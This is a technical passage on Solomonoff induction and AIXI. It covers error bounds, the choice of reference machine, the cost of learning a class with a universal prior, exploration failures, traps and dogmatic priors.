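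The correction term $K(l)$ comes from the method of proof. Consider a predictor that follows M for $l$ steps and then resets the weight of each environment ν to $2^{-K(\nu\mid x)}$. From then on, the usual limit applies to its errors, with $K(\mu\mid x)$ in place of $K(\mu)$. A program can describe this predictor given $l$, so M already contains it as a hypothesis with a weight of about $2^{-K(l)}$. M's log loss therefore exceeds this predictor's by at most about $K(l)$ bits. This correction is usually small; after a million observations, it is at most about 40 bits, plus a constant.

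One can't simply drop it. Suppose the environment prints $l$ zeros and then ones, and let $x$ be the $l$ zeros. Given $x$, a very short program can produce the environment by counting the zeros, printing that many, and then printing ones, so $K(\mu\mid x)$ is about zero. But M gave the coming 1 a probability of only about $2^{-K(l)}$, so the learner's log loss on that bit is about $K(l)$ bits. With the figures used above, that is 25 bits for a typical 20-bit $l$. One can infer the time of the change from the length of the data only by knowing that the data stop exactly there. The learner doesn't know this, because it passes through every length in turn and nothing distinguishes this one.

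Chernov and colleagues therefore also prove a bound with a stricter kind of conditional complexity, in which a program that produces μ from the data must still produce μ when more data follow. This prevents the program from using where the data stop. The correction term becomes the complexity of the randomness deficiency rounded up to a whole number. The deficiency, $\log_2(M(x)/\mu(x))$, is the number of bits by which M fits the data better than the true environment does. It is small for typical data, so the correction usually stays small as the data accumulate, while $K(l)$ tends to grow.

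The newer bound can be much tighter than the original. For example, suppose a sequence repeats a block of $n$ zeros followed by a one, where $n$ is a typical 1,000-bit number. After the first block, the original bound still allows about 1,000 bits of loss, because the length of the data is as complex as $n$. The newer bound allows only about as many bits as it takes to describe a number near 1,000, perhaps 10 or 20.

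Rathmanner and Hutter apply the idea to an agent that starts learning chess without knowing the rules, so most of its early moves are illegal. They suggest that the number of errors it makes after learning the rules is more interesting. A fair assessment might therefore allow a training period and count only later errors. The bound above concerns prediction, so it applies most directly to a learner that watches a stream of games and predicts what comes next. If the training games contain everything that matters about later games, $K(\mu\mid x)$ is small and few errors remain. If the players later switch to a complicated style that the training games didn't include, the description of that style adds to $K(\mu\mid x)$ and raises the limit on future errors.

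An assessor cannot tell from a good training record which of these cases holds. A million zeros might come from an environment that prints only zeros or from one that follows them with a million patternless bits. $K(\mu\mid x)$ is close to zero in the first case and about a million in the second, though the learner has seen the same data in both. To use the bound, the assessor needs an independent reason to believe that the future will resemble the training period.

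### Convergence on individual sequences

All the bounds for random environments are averages over the sequences μ might produce. They imply that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, but the predictions may still fail to converge on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, though this has probability zero, and M's predicted probability of heads would then approach 1 rather than the true value of 1/2. That prediction is reasonable, since such a sequence doesn't look like it came from a fair coin.

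Martin-Löf randomness makes "looks like the work of μ" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every test of randomness that a program could carry out, including the law of large numbers. Equivalently, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$M(x_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(x_{1:n})\quad\text{for all } n.$$

No computable explanation ever assigns the start of such a sequence more than a fixed multiple of the probability that the true explanation assigns it. The endless run of heads fails this test because its probability under the fair coin halves with every toss, while its probability under M stays above a positive constant. The sequences that pass have a total probability of 1, so one might expect M to converge on all of them.

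*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) constructs a universal mixture M and a Martin-Löf random sequence on which M's predictions don't converge to the true probabilities μ. The definition of Martin-Löf randomness keeps the sum of the log ratios between M and μ within fixed limits, but individual terms can still fluctuate and cancel out. The paper leaves open whether some other universal mixture converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

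Hutter earlier found a similar failure in a much smaller class, using a version of randomness defined by that class's own mixture. Suppose the class contains only two hypotheses, a coin that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads a quarter of the time. If heads make up about 36.9% of a sequence and are spread evenly, both coins fit the sequence about equally well forever, so the mixture's predictions settle on neither coin's probability. Yet the sequence counts as random for both coins by the standards of this class. Hutter shows that the problem disappears if the class contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to every value, because some coin near 36.9% then fits better than either of the original two.

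These failures don't affect the expected number of errors, since the sequences on which they occur have a total probability of zero. They matter to someone who wants a guarantee for every sequence that counts as random, which other predictors can provide. Hutter reports a predictor that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, though its known error bound is doubly exponentially worse than M's. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) proposes predicting with the single computable distribution that best explains the data so far. This keeps the total of squared errors finite both in expectation, as in Solomonoff's theorem, and along every Martin-Löf random sequence.

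## Comparing the universal prior with a prior built for the class

A universal prior isn't restricted to the narrow class the environment comes from, so a learner using it starts at a disadvantage to one using a prior built for that class. In passive prediction, this disadvantage is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the class.

### Describing the class, then the member

Suppose a class C contains N environments and a single program can compute the predictions of all of them. The program takes a number from 1 to N and a history, and returns the probability of each possible next symbol in the environment with that number. Let K(C) be the length of the shortest such program, including any code needed to specify N.

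A class prior with equal weights gives the true environment μ a weight of 1/N. By the earlier proof, the learner's expected log loss then exceeds the informed predictor's by at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

Under the universal prior the weight of μ depends on its shortest program, so any reasonably short program for μ gives a limit. One such program consists of a few fixed instructions, the program for the class, and the number of μ within the class. The number takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. It needs no marker to show where it ends, because the program for the class already contains N. Therefore

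$$K(\mu)\le\log_2 N+K(C)+c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every class. The right side also limits the extra log loss of a learner that uses M. Compared with the class prior, the learner pays at most $K(C)+c$ bits more. This is the overhead for not knowing the class in advance.

M can beat the class prior on a few members, but not on many. One such member is the code 0000000000, which has an unusually short program. If the N environments print N different sequences, M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. Saving three bits on a sequence takes a probability of 8/N or more, so M can do this for at most an eighth of them. The same limit applies to every other predictor.

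The class prior's log loss is exactly 10 bits on each of the 1,024 codes. If the overhead is 50 bits, M's log loss is at most 60 bits. The 50-bit figure is an assumption, because no program can compute K in general and the true value depends on the reference machine.

A simplified mixture shows how the learner could use up the extra 50 bits. Suppose it considers only a fair coin, with a weight close to 1, and the true repeating code, with a weight of $2^{-60}$. Each new bit halves the probability of the data under the coin hypothesis, while the code predicts every bit correctly. The two hypotheses have equal weight after 60 bits, at the end of the sixth copy of the code, and five bits later the code has 97% of the weight. A learner with the class prior can identify the code after the first copy.

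The overhead matters less for classes with more members. If the sequences repeat a block of a million bits, specifying the block takes a million bits under the class prior, so an overhead of 60 bits would add less than 0.01%. A universal learner looks slow by comparison in the smallest classes, where a learner using the class prior has almost nothing left to learn.

### Comparing M with any computable predictor

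The same argument works without counting members. The class mixture is itself a computable rule that gives each next symbol a probability, so it is one of the environments that M averages over. So is any other computable predictor ρ that outputs probabilities. M is at least as large as each term in its sum, which gives

$$-\log_2 M(x)\le-\log_2\rho(x)+K(\rho)+c\qquad\text{for every sequence }x.$$

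The left side is M's total log loss, and the first term on the right is ρ's. For a weather forecasting program 100,000 bits long, M's total log loss will never exceed the program's by more than about 100,000 bits, whatever the weather does. The inequality holds for every individual sequence, wherever it came from. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses it to show that M predicts well even in some environments that no program can compute, as long as a computable predictor does well there.

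A class's total weight under the universal prior also limits how much error is added by using that prior instead of one built for the class. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, compare a mixture over many environments with a mixture over one family of them. If the family has total weight $w(A)$, the large mixture's squared error exceeds the family mixture's by at most $\ln(1/w(A))$, on average over the family. For an exact mixture, this follows from dropping every term outside the family, which leaves $w(A)$ times the family's own mixture. If the family has a thousandth of the total weight, the large mixture's log loss is at most about 10 bits higher than the family mixture's. The paper is mainly about predictors that only approximate the mixture, whose extra error on rare families can be far larger.

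This limit can be much lower than the one based on K(C), but it guarantees less. Each member counts toward the average in proportion to its prior weight. If a family contains one very simple environment and a thousand complicated ones, nearly all its weight belongs to the simple one, so the average depends little on the others.

### A coin of unknown bias

The class of coins with unknown bias has one member for every number between 0 and 1. The usual class prior spreads its weight evenly over this interval. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule: after $n$ tosses with $n_1$ heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$.

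No single bias has a positive weight under this prior, so the limit $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ is infinite and useless. Hutter explains how to replace it. After $n$ tosses, the data determine the bias only to within about $1/\sqrt n$. All the biases in a range of that width around the true one predict the tosses about equally well, and together they have a weight of about $1/\sqrt n$. The mixture's log loss therefore exceeds the informed predictor's by about

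$$\log_2\sqrt n=\tfrac12\log_2 n$$

bits. For a fair coin, the full formula gives at most about 9.6 bits after a million tosses, and every tenfold increase in the number of tosses adds another 1.7. A class with $d$ unknown parameters costs about $d$ times as much. This total has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, large errors remain extremely rare.

The universal prior gives a positive weight to every coin whose bias a program can compute. Its extra log loss on such a coin is at most about K(μ) bits, however many times the coin is tossed. On every computable bias, a universal learner therefore eventually has a lower total log loss than the class mixture, although its prior was not built for coins.

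How soon this happens depends on the bias. If a fair coin has a complexity of 10 bits, the two limits cross between one and two million tosses. A bias with thirty patternless decimal digits takes about 100 bits to describe, and the limits cross only after around $10^{60}$ tosses. Laplace's rule is a short formula, so by the general inequality M never does worse than the rule by more than a small overhead, even before the limits cross. This also holds for a coin whose bias no program can compute.

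The class mixture's disadvantage comes partly from a poor choice of class prior. Suppose the coin always lands heads. With the even prior, the total log loss is $\log_2(n+1)$, or about 20 bits after a million tosses. Hutter considers a prior that puts half its weight on the coin that always lands heads and spreads the other half evenly. With this prior, the total log loss on the same sequence never reaches 1 bit. Someone might also give positive weight to the fair coin, a bias of one in six, and any other value that seems special. Hutter observes that this process naturally ends with a positive weight for every computable bias, which the universal prior provides.

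### The invariance theorem

All these comparisons leave out an additive constant, which depends on the reference machine and can be several times the whole cost of a ten-bit code. The invariance theorem limits how much it can change. For any two suitable reference machines U and V, there is a number $b$ such that

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+b\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

Here $b$ is the length of the interpreter that lets U run programs written for V. Swapping U and V gives a bound in the other direction.

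The word "suitable" excludes some machines that can run every program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that accepts program number $q$ only as a row of $q$ ones. A program that takes 20 bits on another machine could take a million ones on this one, so no fixed constant bounds the difference in length.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that in passive prediction, changing the universal machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. An agent that chooses its own actions has no such guarantee. Even in prediction, the invariance theorem gives no upper limit on the constant that holds for all pairs of machines, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) points out. The paper adds that the theorem doesn't determine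 how quickly complexities measured on different machines converge.

### A machine that adds 1,000 bits

Lengthening every program is not enough to slow the learner down. Suppose a machine ignores the first 1,000 bits of its program and runs the rest normally. Every program is then 1,000 bits longer, so the limit on errors rises by 1,000. But random input still produces each output with the same probability as before, so M's predictions don't change. To make the codes harder to learn, the machine has to give more weight to something else.

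Take an ordinary reference machine and a rival environment that suits the codes badly. The rival produces its first ten bits with a fair coin. After that, each bit has a 49% chance of repeating the bit ten places earlier and a 51% chance of being the opposite. The new machine reads the first 1,000 bits of its program. If they are all zeros, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. Otherwise it uses the rest as coin flips to simulate the rival. With ρ for the rival, the new mixture is

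$$M'(x)=2^{-1000}M(x)+(1-2^{-1000})\,\rho(x).$$

The new machine can run every program of the old one, because a prefix of 1,000 zeros serves as the interpreter. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that a universal mixture stays universal when it is mixed with another environment of the kind it covers. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show that every universal mixture is the coin-flip prior of some universal machine, so changing the weights is equivalent to changing the machine.

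On any of the 1,024 codes, the rival gives each true bit after the first ten a probability of 0.49 and so loses slightly more than one bit of log loss per step. It started with a $2^{1000}$-fold advantage, so the learner keeps following it and makes more than 900 wrong predictions in a row, while the same ten bits repeat more than 90 times. The learner's total log loss is between 1,000 and 1,060 bits. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem because the codes are complex on the new machine.

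A machine that favours the codes is just as easy to build. If the program starts with 0, the machine simulates the class mixture, and if it starts with 1, the machine runs the rest of the program normally. Specifying a code now takes at most 11 bits, and specifying any other environment takes only one bit more than before. Müller uses the same device in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* to raise the probability of a single string of a million random bits from about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to at least one half.

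| Predictor | Total log loss on a ten-bit code |
|---|---|
| Class prior | exactly 10 bits |
| M on the machine that favours the codes | at most 11 bits |
| M with an assumed overhead of 50 bits | at most 60 bits |
| M on the machine with the rival | 1,000 to 1,060 bits |

The last three rows all describe universal learners, so the theory alone can't determine how quickly a universal learner handles a class this small.

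### Attempts to define a natural machine

Most people would call the ordinary machine natural and the two modified ones contrived. Several authors have looked for a definition that supports this judgement.

One proposal is to accept a machine only if a short interpreter connects it to a standard one. Requiring short interpreters in both directions would exclude the machine with the rival. An ordinary machine can simulate it with a short program, since a row of 1,000 zeros is easy to describe, but the machine with the rival needs 1,000 bits to simulate the ordinary machine. Leike objects that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Someone who took the machine with the rival as the standard would reject the ordinary machine by the same test.

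Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. After a universal machine reads the first bit of its program, it treats the remaining bits as some other machine would, and for at least one value of the first bit, that other machine is also universal. Müller imagines a random walk that moves from machine to machine with each bit read, always staying among universal machines. Contrived machines should be hard to reach, so the walk should rarely visit them. The long-run share of time spent on each machine would be its natural weight, and averaging over machines with these weights would remove the arbitrary choice.

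Müller proved that these long-run shares don't exist. The walk can enter an endless series of machines, each almost certain to lead to the next, and with positive probability it never comes back. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly simulates slightly altered copies of itself.

The method does work for some smaller sets of machines, but then one has to choose the set. If a set works, relabelling all its machines' outputs by a fixed computable rule gives another set that works equally well. The relabelling could exchange the repeating codes with patternless sequences, so which of them count as simple would depend on the set chosen. Müller argues, but does not prove, that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will have the same ambiguity. Deciding beforehand which outputs ought to be simple would remove the ambiguity, but that would already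 be a choice of prior.

Another approach is to look for the best weights. Hutter argued that weights of $2^{-K}$ are optimal because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other weights that a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, shows that one can rewrite every universal mixture so that its weights have this property. This includes the mixture with the rival, so we can't use the property to identify a natural machine.

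In 2009, Hutter called identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. A more practical response is to choose a machine for its purpose. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs. They point out that a universal machine need not give high probability to the tasks people care about, and that one can change the distribution over programs without losing universality. The machine that favours the codes is an extreme case of a machine chosen for its purpose. This approach can remove nearly all of the overhead, but only for someone who already knows the class.

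### Many tasks in one history

A learner that doesn't know the class can still avoid incurring the overhead repeatedly if it keeps its memory between tasks. Suppose it receives 100 tasks, each a 100-bit string made by picking one of the 1,024 codes at random and printing it ten times. The class prior, applied afresh to each task, takes 10 bits per task, or 1,000 bits in total.

If the universal learner is reset after every task, it has to relearn that the sequence is a repeating ten-bit block. With the assumed overhead of 50 bits, each task can take up to 60 bits, and the total can reach 6,000.

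The learner can also treat all 100 tasks as one long sequence. Restarting the class prior every 100 bits is a computable way to predict this sequence, and its description is only slightly longer than that of the class. By the general inequality, M's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits plus one overhead. If the overhead is still about 50 bits, the total is at most about 1,050 bits, or 10.5 bits per task. After 10,000 tasks, the average would be at most about 10.005 bits.

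The series of tasks is a single random environment, and an informed predictor would use the class prior in it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) analyses such sequences of blocks and concludes that Solomonoff's method predicts the next block well once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that generates it. The method still needs about 10 bits to learn each new code, because the earlier codes contain no information about it.

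The calculation assumes that the learner can determine where each task begins. Here it can, because every task is exactly 100 bits long, a rule that takes few bits to describe. A visible marker at the start of each task would also work. If tasks ended at random moments without any sign, every change of task would add bits of loss, even for a predictor built for the class.

A long history can also correct a class prior that is wrong about how often each code occurs. Suppose that 90% of the tasks use one of 16 favourite codes. Someone who knew these codes could predict the tasks with an average loss of about 5 bits each. Specifying the 16 codes takes about 116 bits. A universal learner might therefore need around 40 tasks to make up for these bits and its overhead. After that, its total loss would be lower than that of a class prior that keeps treating all codes as equally likely.

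Hutter recommends using earlier knowledge in the same way, by writing it as a sequence $y$, placing it before the new data $x$, and predicting with $M(yx)$. In *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) he calls this a kind of grand transfer learning scheme. A person learning an unfamiliar board game also brings long experience of other games and much else. Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary, but he expects the choice among reasonable machines to matter much less once the combined sequence is long.

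Background data helps only if it counts against the wrong hypotheses. The rival from the 1,000-bit machine would predict a library of ordinary text very badly, so a learner that had read the library would have discarded that rival before the first code arrived. But one can design a rival that predicts exactly as M does until a ten-bit block has repeated several times, then favours the opposite bits. If the library contains no such repetition, reading it doesn't change this rival's advantage.

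## Allowing for actions, rewards and exploration

A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the results of the action it chose. For example, an agent that tries one of 1,024 codes and finds it wrong learns almost nothing about the others. The bounds on prediction errors therefore don't apply to agents in general, and for some classes of environments no comparable bound is possible.

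### One rewarded action among many

In Hutter's OnlyOne class, one of N possible actions earns a reward of 1 in every cycle and all the others earn 0. The agent may know this in advance, but not which action is rewarded. Until its first success it receives only zeros, so a deterministic agent tries the actions in an order fixed in advance. If the rewarded action comes last in that order, the agent fails N − 1 times. This is true of every deterministic agent, including AIXI, and an agent that repeats failed actions fails even more often.

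The rewarded actions in this class have a complexity of about $\log_2 N$ bits, so N is about $2^{K(\mu)}$. Any limit on failures that depends only on $K(\mu)$ must therefore be at least about $2^{K(\mu)}$. When $K(\mu)$ is 40 bits, a passive learner makes at most about 40 mistakes, while an agent can fail about a trillion times. Hutter considers a limit this large uninformative, because the agents he is interested in live for far fewer than $2^{K(\mu)}$ cycles. He doesn't count this against AIXI, since no other unbiased agent could do better.

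In the active code example, N is 1,024, so the worst case is 1,023 failures. If all codes are equally likely, every number of failures from 0 to 1,023 is equally likely, and the average is 511.5. No strategy has a lower average. In the passive version, the worst case was ten mistakes and the average was five.

The theorem on total prediction error still holds for the rewards the agent receives, but it does little to limit failures, because the agent can predict its failures very accurately and still keep failing. Before the first attempt, the class mixture gives failure a probability of 1,023/1,024. After one failure, it gives another failure a probability of 1,022/1,023, and so on. Whichever attempt succeeds, the probabilities of the failures and the final success multiply to 1/1,024, so the total log loss is 10 bits for every code, as in the passive version. The first 512 failures together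 account for only one of these bits.

Richer feedback removes most of the difference. Suppose the agent enters one bit at a time and learns after each whether it was right. A wrong bit then reveals the right one, so the agent enters at most ten wrong bits, or five on average, before it knows the code. If the agent enters whole codes but learns how many bits were correct, it can start with 0000000000 and then change one position at a time, which reveals the code after at most ten failures. If it learns which bits were correct, it knows the code after at most one failure.

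The universal prior helps when the code is simple. At most $2^k$ codes have a complexity of $k$ bits or less, so an agent that tries simpler codes first finds a code with a complexity of 5 bits within 32 attempts. Most of the 1,024 codes have no such short description, and the search order makes little difference for them.

Information received before the search begins can prevent many failures. If a manual narrows the possible codes to 16, it provides six bits of information and reduces the worst case from 1,023 failures to 15. In the passive version, the same six bits reduce the worst case only from ten mistakes to four.

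### Predicting a sequence from rewards alone

Hutter proved that AIXI makes at most about $2^K$ errors when it predicts a deterministic binary sequence of complexity K and maximises only its next reward. This is much weaker than the bound for Solomonoff's learner. One might expect AIXI to predict just as well, because even if it learns only whether each prediction was right, it can always work out the true bit.

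In the halving argument, every error removed at least half of the surviving weight. This can fail for AIXI, because its hypotheses include every computable way rewards could depend on predictions, not just sequences. For example, one program gives no reward whatever the agent predicts. If most of the weight belongs to programs like this one, a wrong prediction refutes very few of them, because they correctly predicted that there would be no reward.

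*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves that each error must still remove a minimum amount of weight. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the true program, about $2^{-K}$. This program predicts a reward for the correct bit. If AIXI chooses the other bit, the programs that predict a reward for that bit must together weigh at least $\alpha$, or AIXI would have chosen the correct one. AIXI discards those programs when no reward arrives. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so AIXI can make at most $1/\alpha$ errors. For a 20-bit sequence, an error may remove only a millionth of the weight, so the limit is about a million errors instead of 20.

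Even a passive learner can lose the benefit of halving if it follows only its most probable hypothesis instead of the weighted average. Chernov and colleagues point out that an error may then eliminate just one environment.

Hutter doubted that AIXI needs $2^K$ errors. He conjectured that a bound proportional to K holds for the version that maximises only the next reward. He gave two arguments, which he admitted were weak. The formulas for AIXI and Solomonoff's learner are similar, and he couldn't construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than a constant times K. In 2009 he still listed as open whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's learner, and neither a proof of the conjecture nor a counterexample seems to have appeared since. For versions that plan further ahead, an unfortunate reference machine can prevent AIXI from ever learning a simple sequence, as an example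 below shows.

Hutter suggests that even the $2^K$ bound could become useful if the agent has already seen enough informative data. Replacing $K(\mu)$ with $K(\mu \mid h)$, the complexity of the environment given the history $h$, would reduce the bound to a small constant once $h$ reveals most of the environment. But he later noted that the weight AIXI gives an environment $\nu$ after updating on $h$ isn't proportional to $2^{-K(\nu \mid h)}$, so the bound doesn't automatically shrink as data accumulate.

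### Learning among N arbitrary environments

The code example has a simple structure, since one success solves it permanently. In general, an action may have delayed effects, rewards may be random, and the same situation may never occur twice. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves a bound that covers all these cases, provided the agent knows that the true environment is one of N candidates.

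The agent discounts future rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Its effective horizon, roughly how far ahead it cares about, is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A step counts as bad if the agent's expected future reward is more than $\epsilon$ below the best achievable from there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of bad steps is at most of the order of

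$$\frac{N}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\,\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)},$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. With the other quantities fixed, this is N log² N.

The algorithm that achieves this keeps a list of environments that are still plausible. At each step it takes the optimal policy for each environment on the list and finds the one whose value differs most between two of the environments. If the difference is more than $\epsilon/4$, the algorithm follows that policy for a fixed period and compares the reward it collects with both environments' forecasts, at least one of which must be substantially wrong. It removes an environment once its accumulated forecast errors are too large to be due to chance. If no difference is more than $\epsilon/4$, the remaining environments all give similar values to each of these policies, so the optimal policy for any remaining environment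 is nearly optimal for the true one.

Simpler algorithms count how often each action leads from one state to another. Lattimore and colleagues couldn't rely on such counts, because in an arbitrary environment the agent may never revisit a state. The agent can still test forecasts of total reward in such an environment.

The linear growth in N is unavoidable in general. The paper constructs N environments that differ only in which of N actions gives a slightly higher reward, and shows that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $\frac{N}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log(1/\delta)$ steps. For passive prediction among N deterministic sequences, the limit was $\log_2 N$ mistakes. With a million candidates, that is 20 mistakes for a predictor, while an agent can take millions of bad steps.

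The bound describes how the number of bad steps grows, but it is a poor estimate of the number itself. For 1,024 environments, the constants in the proof give a limit of hundreds of billions of steps or more, but trying the codes one by one solves the code example with at most 1,023 failures. The bound can also greatly overstate the growth in classes with more structure. For environments with a small number of states, the theorem gives a limit that is exponential in the number of states, while specialised algorithms need at most about the square of that number. This is possible because each observation about one state counts for or against many environments at once, much as one bit does in passive prediction.

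An infinite class can still have a bound if finitely many environments approximate it well enough. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in the value of any policy after any history. If the class is compact under this distance, then for any $\epsilon$ a finite number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ covers it, and this number replaces N in the bound. Slot machines with an unknown chance of paying out form such a class. Every policy has nearly the same value on two machines whose chances differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so a finite grid of chances is enough to cover the class.

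The class of environments with codes of every possible length isn't compact. For any two of these environments, entering one of their codes has a very different value in each, so no finite set of them can represent the rest. No matter how many codes an agent has tried, the true one may be longer. The class of all computable environments contains this class and isn't compact either, and no agent has a finite bound that holds for every environment in it.

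### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When an algorithm is judged by its number of bad steps, it can lower that number by jumping into a trap where all future rewards are zero whatever it does. After that, it can never fall short of the best achievable reward, so no later step counts as bad. Lattimore and colleagues see this as a fault in the criterion, since jumping into such a trap is clearly bad by any realistic standard.

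Hutter's heaven-or-hell class is the simplest example of a trap. It has two environments and two actions, and only the first action matters. In one environment, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that knows its environment always gets the maximum reward, but an agent that doesn't has no evidence before its first action, so either choice gets it nothing in one of the two environments. Choosing at random gives it only an even chance of the maximum reward in each.

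After a single action, the agent learns which environment it is in, but it loses all its future reward, even though the class has only two members, each with a very short description. No bound on lost reward can be small in this class, however quickly the agent learns.

Hutter considered it fairer to judge each decision given the history that precedes it. The fatal first action then counts as one wrong decision, and every later decision counts as right. He called an agent asymptotically optimal if the share of wrong decisions tends to zero, and expected AIXI to achieve this in every relevant environment. Later definitions of asymptotic optimality also compare the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so they treat an agent stuck in a trap as optimal.

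### How an agent can stop exploring too soon

AIXI need not be asymptotically optimal even when there are no traps. Its predictions converge for the actions it takes, but choosing the best action also requires accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take. Hutter identified a condition that would make AIXI asymptotically optimal, at least for a limited planning horizon. In what he calls uniform environments, the prediction error for any alternative action is never more than a constant times the error for the chosen one. But he notes that some relevant environments aren't uniform. The earlier case of an agent that always enters 0000000000 shows that the active code example isn't uniform.

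A Bayes-optimal agent, one that maximises its average reward under its prior, may have a good reason to stay with a familiar action. Suppose lever A always pays 0.5. Lever B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives the first possibility a probability of 1%. A single pull of B would settle the question. It would probably cost 0.5, with a small chance of gaining 0.5 in every round from then on. If future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ each round, trying B is worthwhile only if

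$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>99.$$

An agent whose effective horizon is shorter than 99 rounds never pulls lever B. If B pays 1, the agent forever earns half of what it could have. Its belief that B pays 1 stays at 1%, since pulling A provides no evidence about B.

Never pulling B is still the best policy on average under the agent's prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in this sense. No agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with their universal weights, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in each one. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

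Hutter showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This includes always taking the same action, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from agents that learn nothing.

### The dogmatic prior

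The lever agent stops exploring because its horizon is short. Leike and Hutter showed that a poor choice of reference machine can also stop an agent with a long horizon from exploring. They call the resulting prior dogmatic because the agent keeps following an arbitrary policy π when it expects to be punished for deviating.

Their construction starts from any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π. It adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

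$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because it gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees. Their weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to ε, however long the history becomes. Measure value on a scale where 1 means receiving the maximum reward forever. If the agent deviates from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so the value of deviating is at most

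$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

The agent follows π as long as the value of π under ξ is greater than ε. With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95% certain that any deviation leads to permanent punishment, and it never collects the evidence that would prove this wrong.

The code example needs a small change to show the effect. Suppose that entering 0000000000 always earns 0.1, while the true code earns 1. Let π be the policy of always entering 0000000000. The agent's estimate of the value of π converges to 0.1, so one can choose an ε that always stays below the estimate. With the resulting prior, AIXI enters 0000000000 forever and earns a tenth of what it could. Without the 0.1 reward, the estimate would fall towards zero, and the threat of punishment would eventually stop deterring the agent from trying other codes.

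A similar prior can prevent a far-sighted AIXI from learning the sequence 010101…, even though each reward reveals the true bit. Let π be the policy of always predicting 0, which is right half the time, so its value stays well above zero. For a small enough ε, AIXI predicts 0 forever and is wrong about every second bit. The version that maximises only its next reward avoids this, because it eventually learns to expect no reward for predicting 0 when the next bit is 1. This is consistent with Hutter's $2^K$ bound, which applies to that version.

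In passive prediction, a bad machine has a limited effect. The machine with the 1,000-bit rival delayed the learner by about 1,000 bits of log loss before the data refuted the rival. In the dogmatic prior, the misleading environment's false predictions are only about actions the agent never takes, so the data never refute them. AIXI therefore has no equivalent of the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter conclude that, without further assumptions about the machine, one can't guarantee that AIXI succeeds even in every bandit problem (repeatedly choosing among levers with fixed but unknown payout probabilities) or sequence prediction task. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions the same construction as a reason why AIXI doesn't in general converge to optimal behaviour, as some had conjectured it would.

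Leike and Hutter also built a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about the first $m$ steps. The new machine reads the first $m$ bits of its program as a random key and flips the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. The environment therefore receives random actions whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward. This machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. Unlike the dogmatic prior, this prior stops working if the agent's lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

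### Classes in which Bayes-optimal agents succeed

An agent can do better if its prior covers only a suitable class of environments. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the agent's lifetime grows. He showed that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class.

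The reason is short. Suppose some policy falls short of the best average reward by $\Delta_\nu$ in environment ν, and each $\Delta_\nu$ tends to zero as the lifetime grows. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the weighted average of reward, so its weighted average shortfall is at most $\sum_\nu w_\nu\Delta_\nu$. No shortfall can be negative, so its shortfall in the true environment μ is at most

$$\frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\Delta_\nu,$$

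which also tends to zero. This argument allows much slower learning than the bounds for prediction do. The factor is $1/w_\mu$ rather than its logarithm, which for 1,024 equally weighted environments is 1,024 instead of 10.

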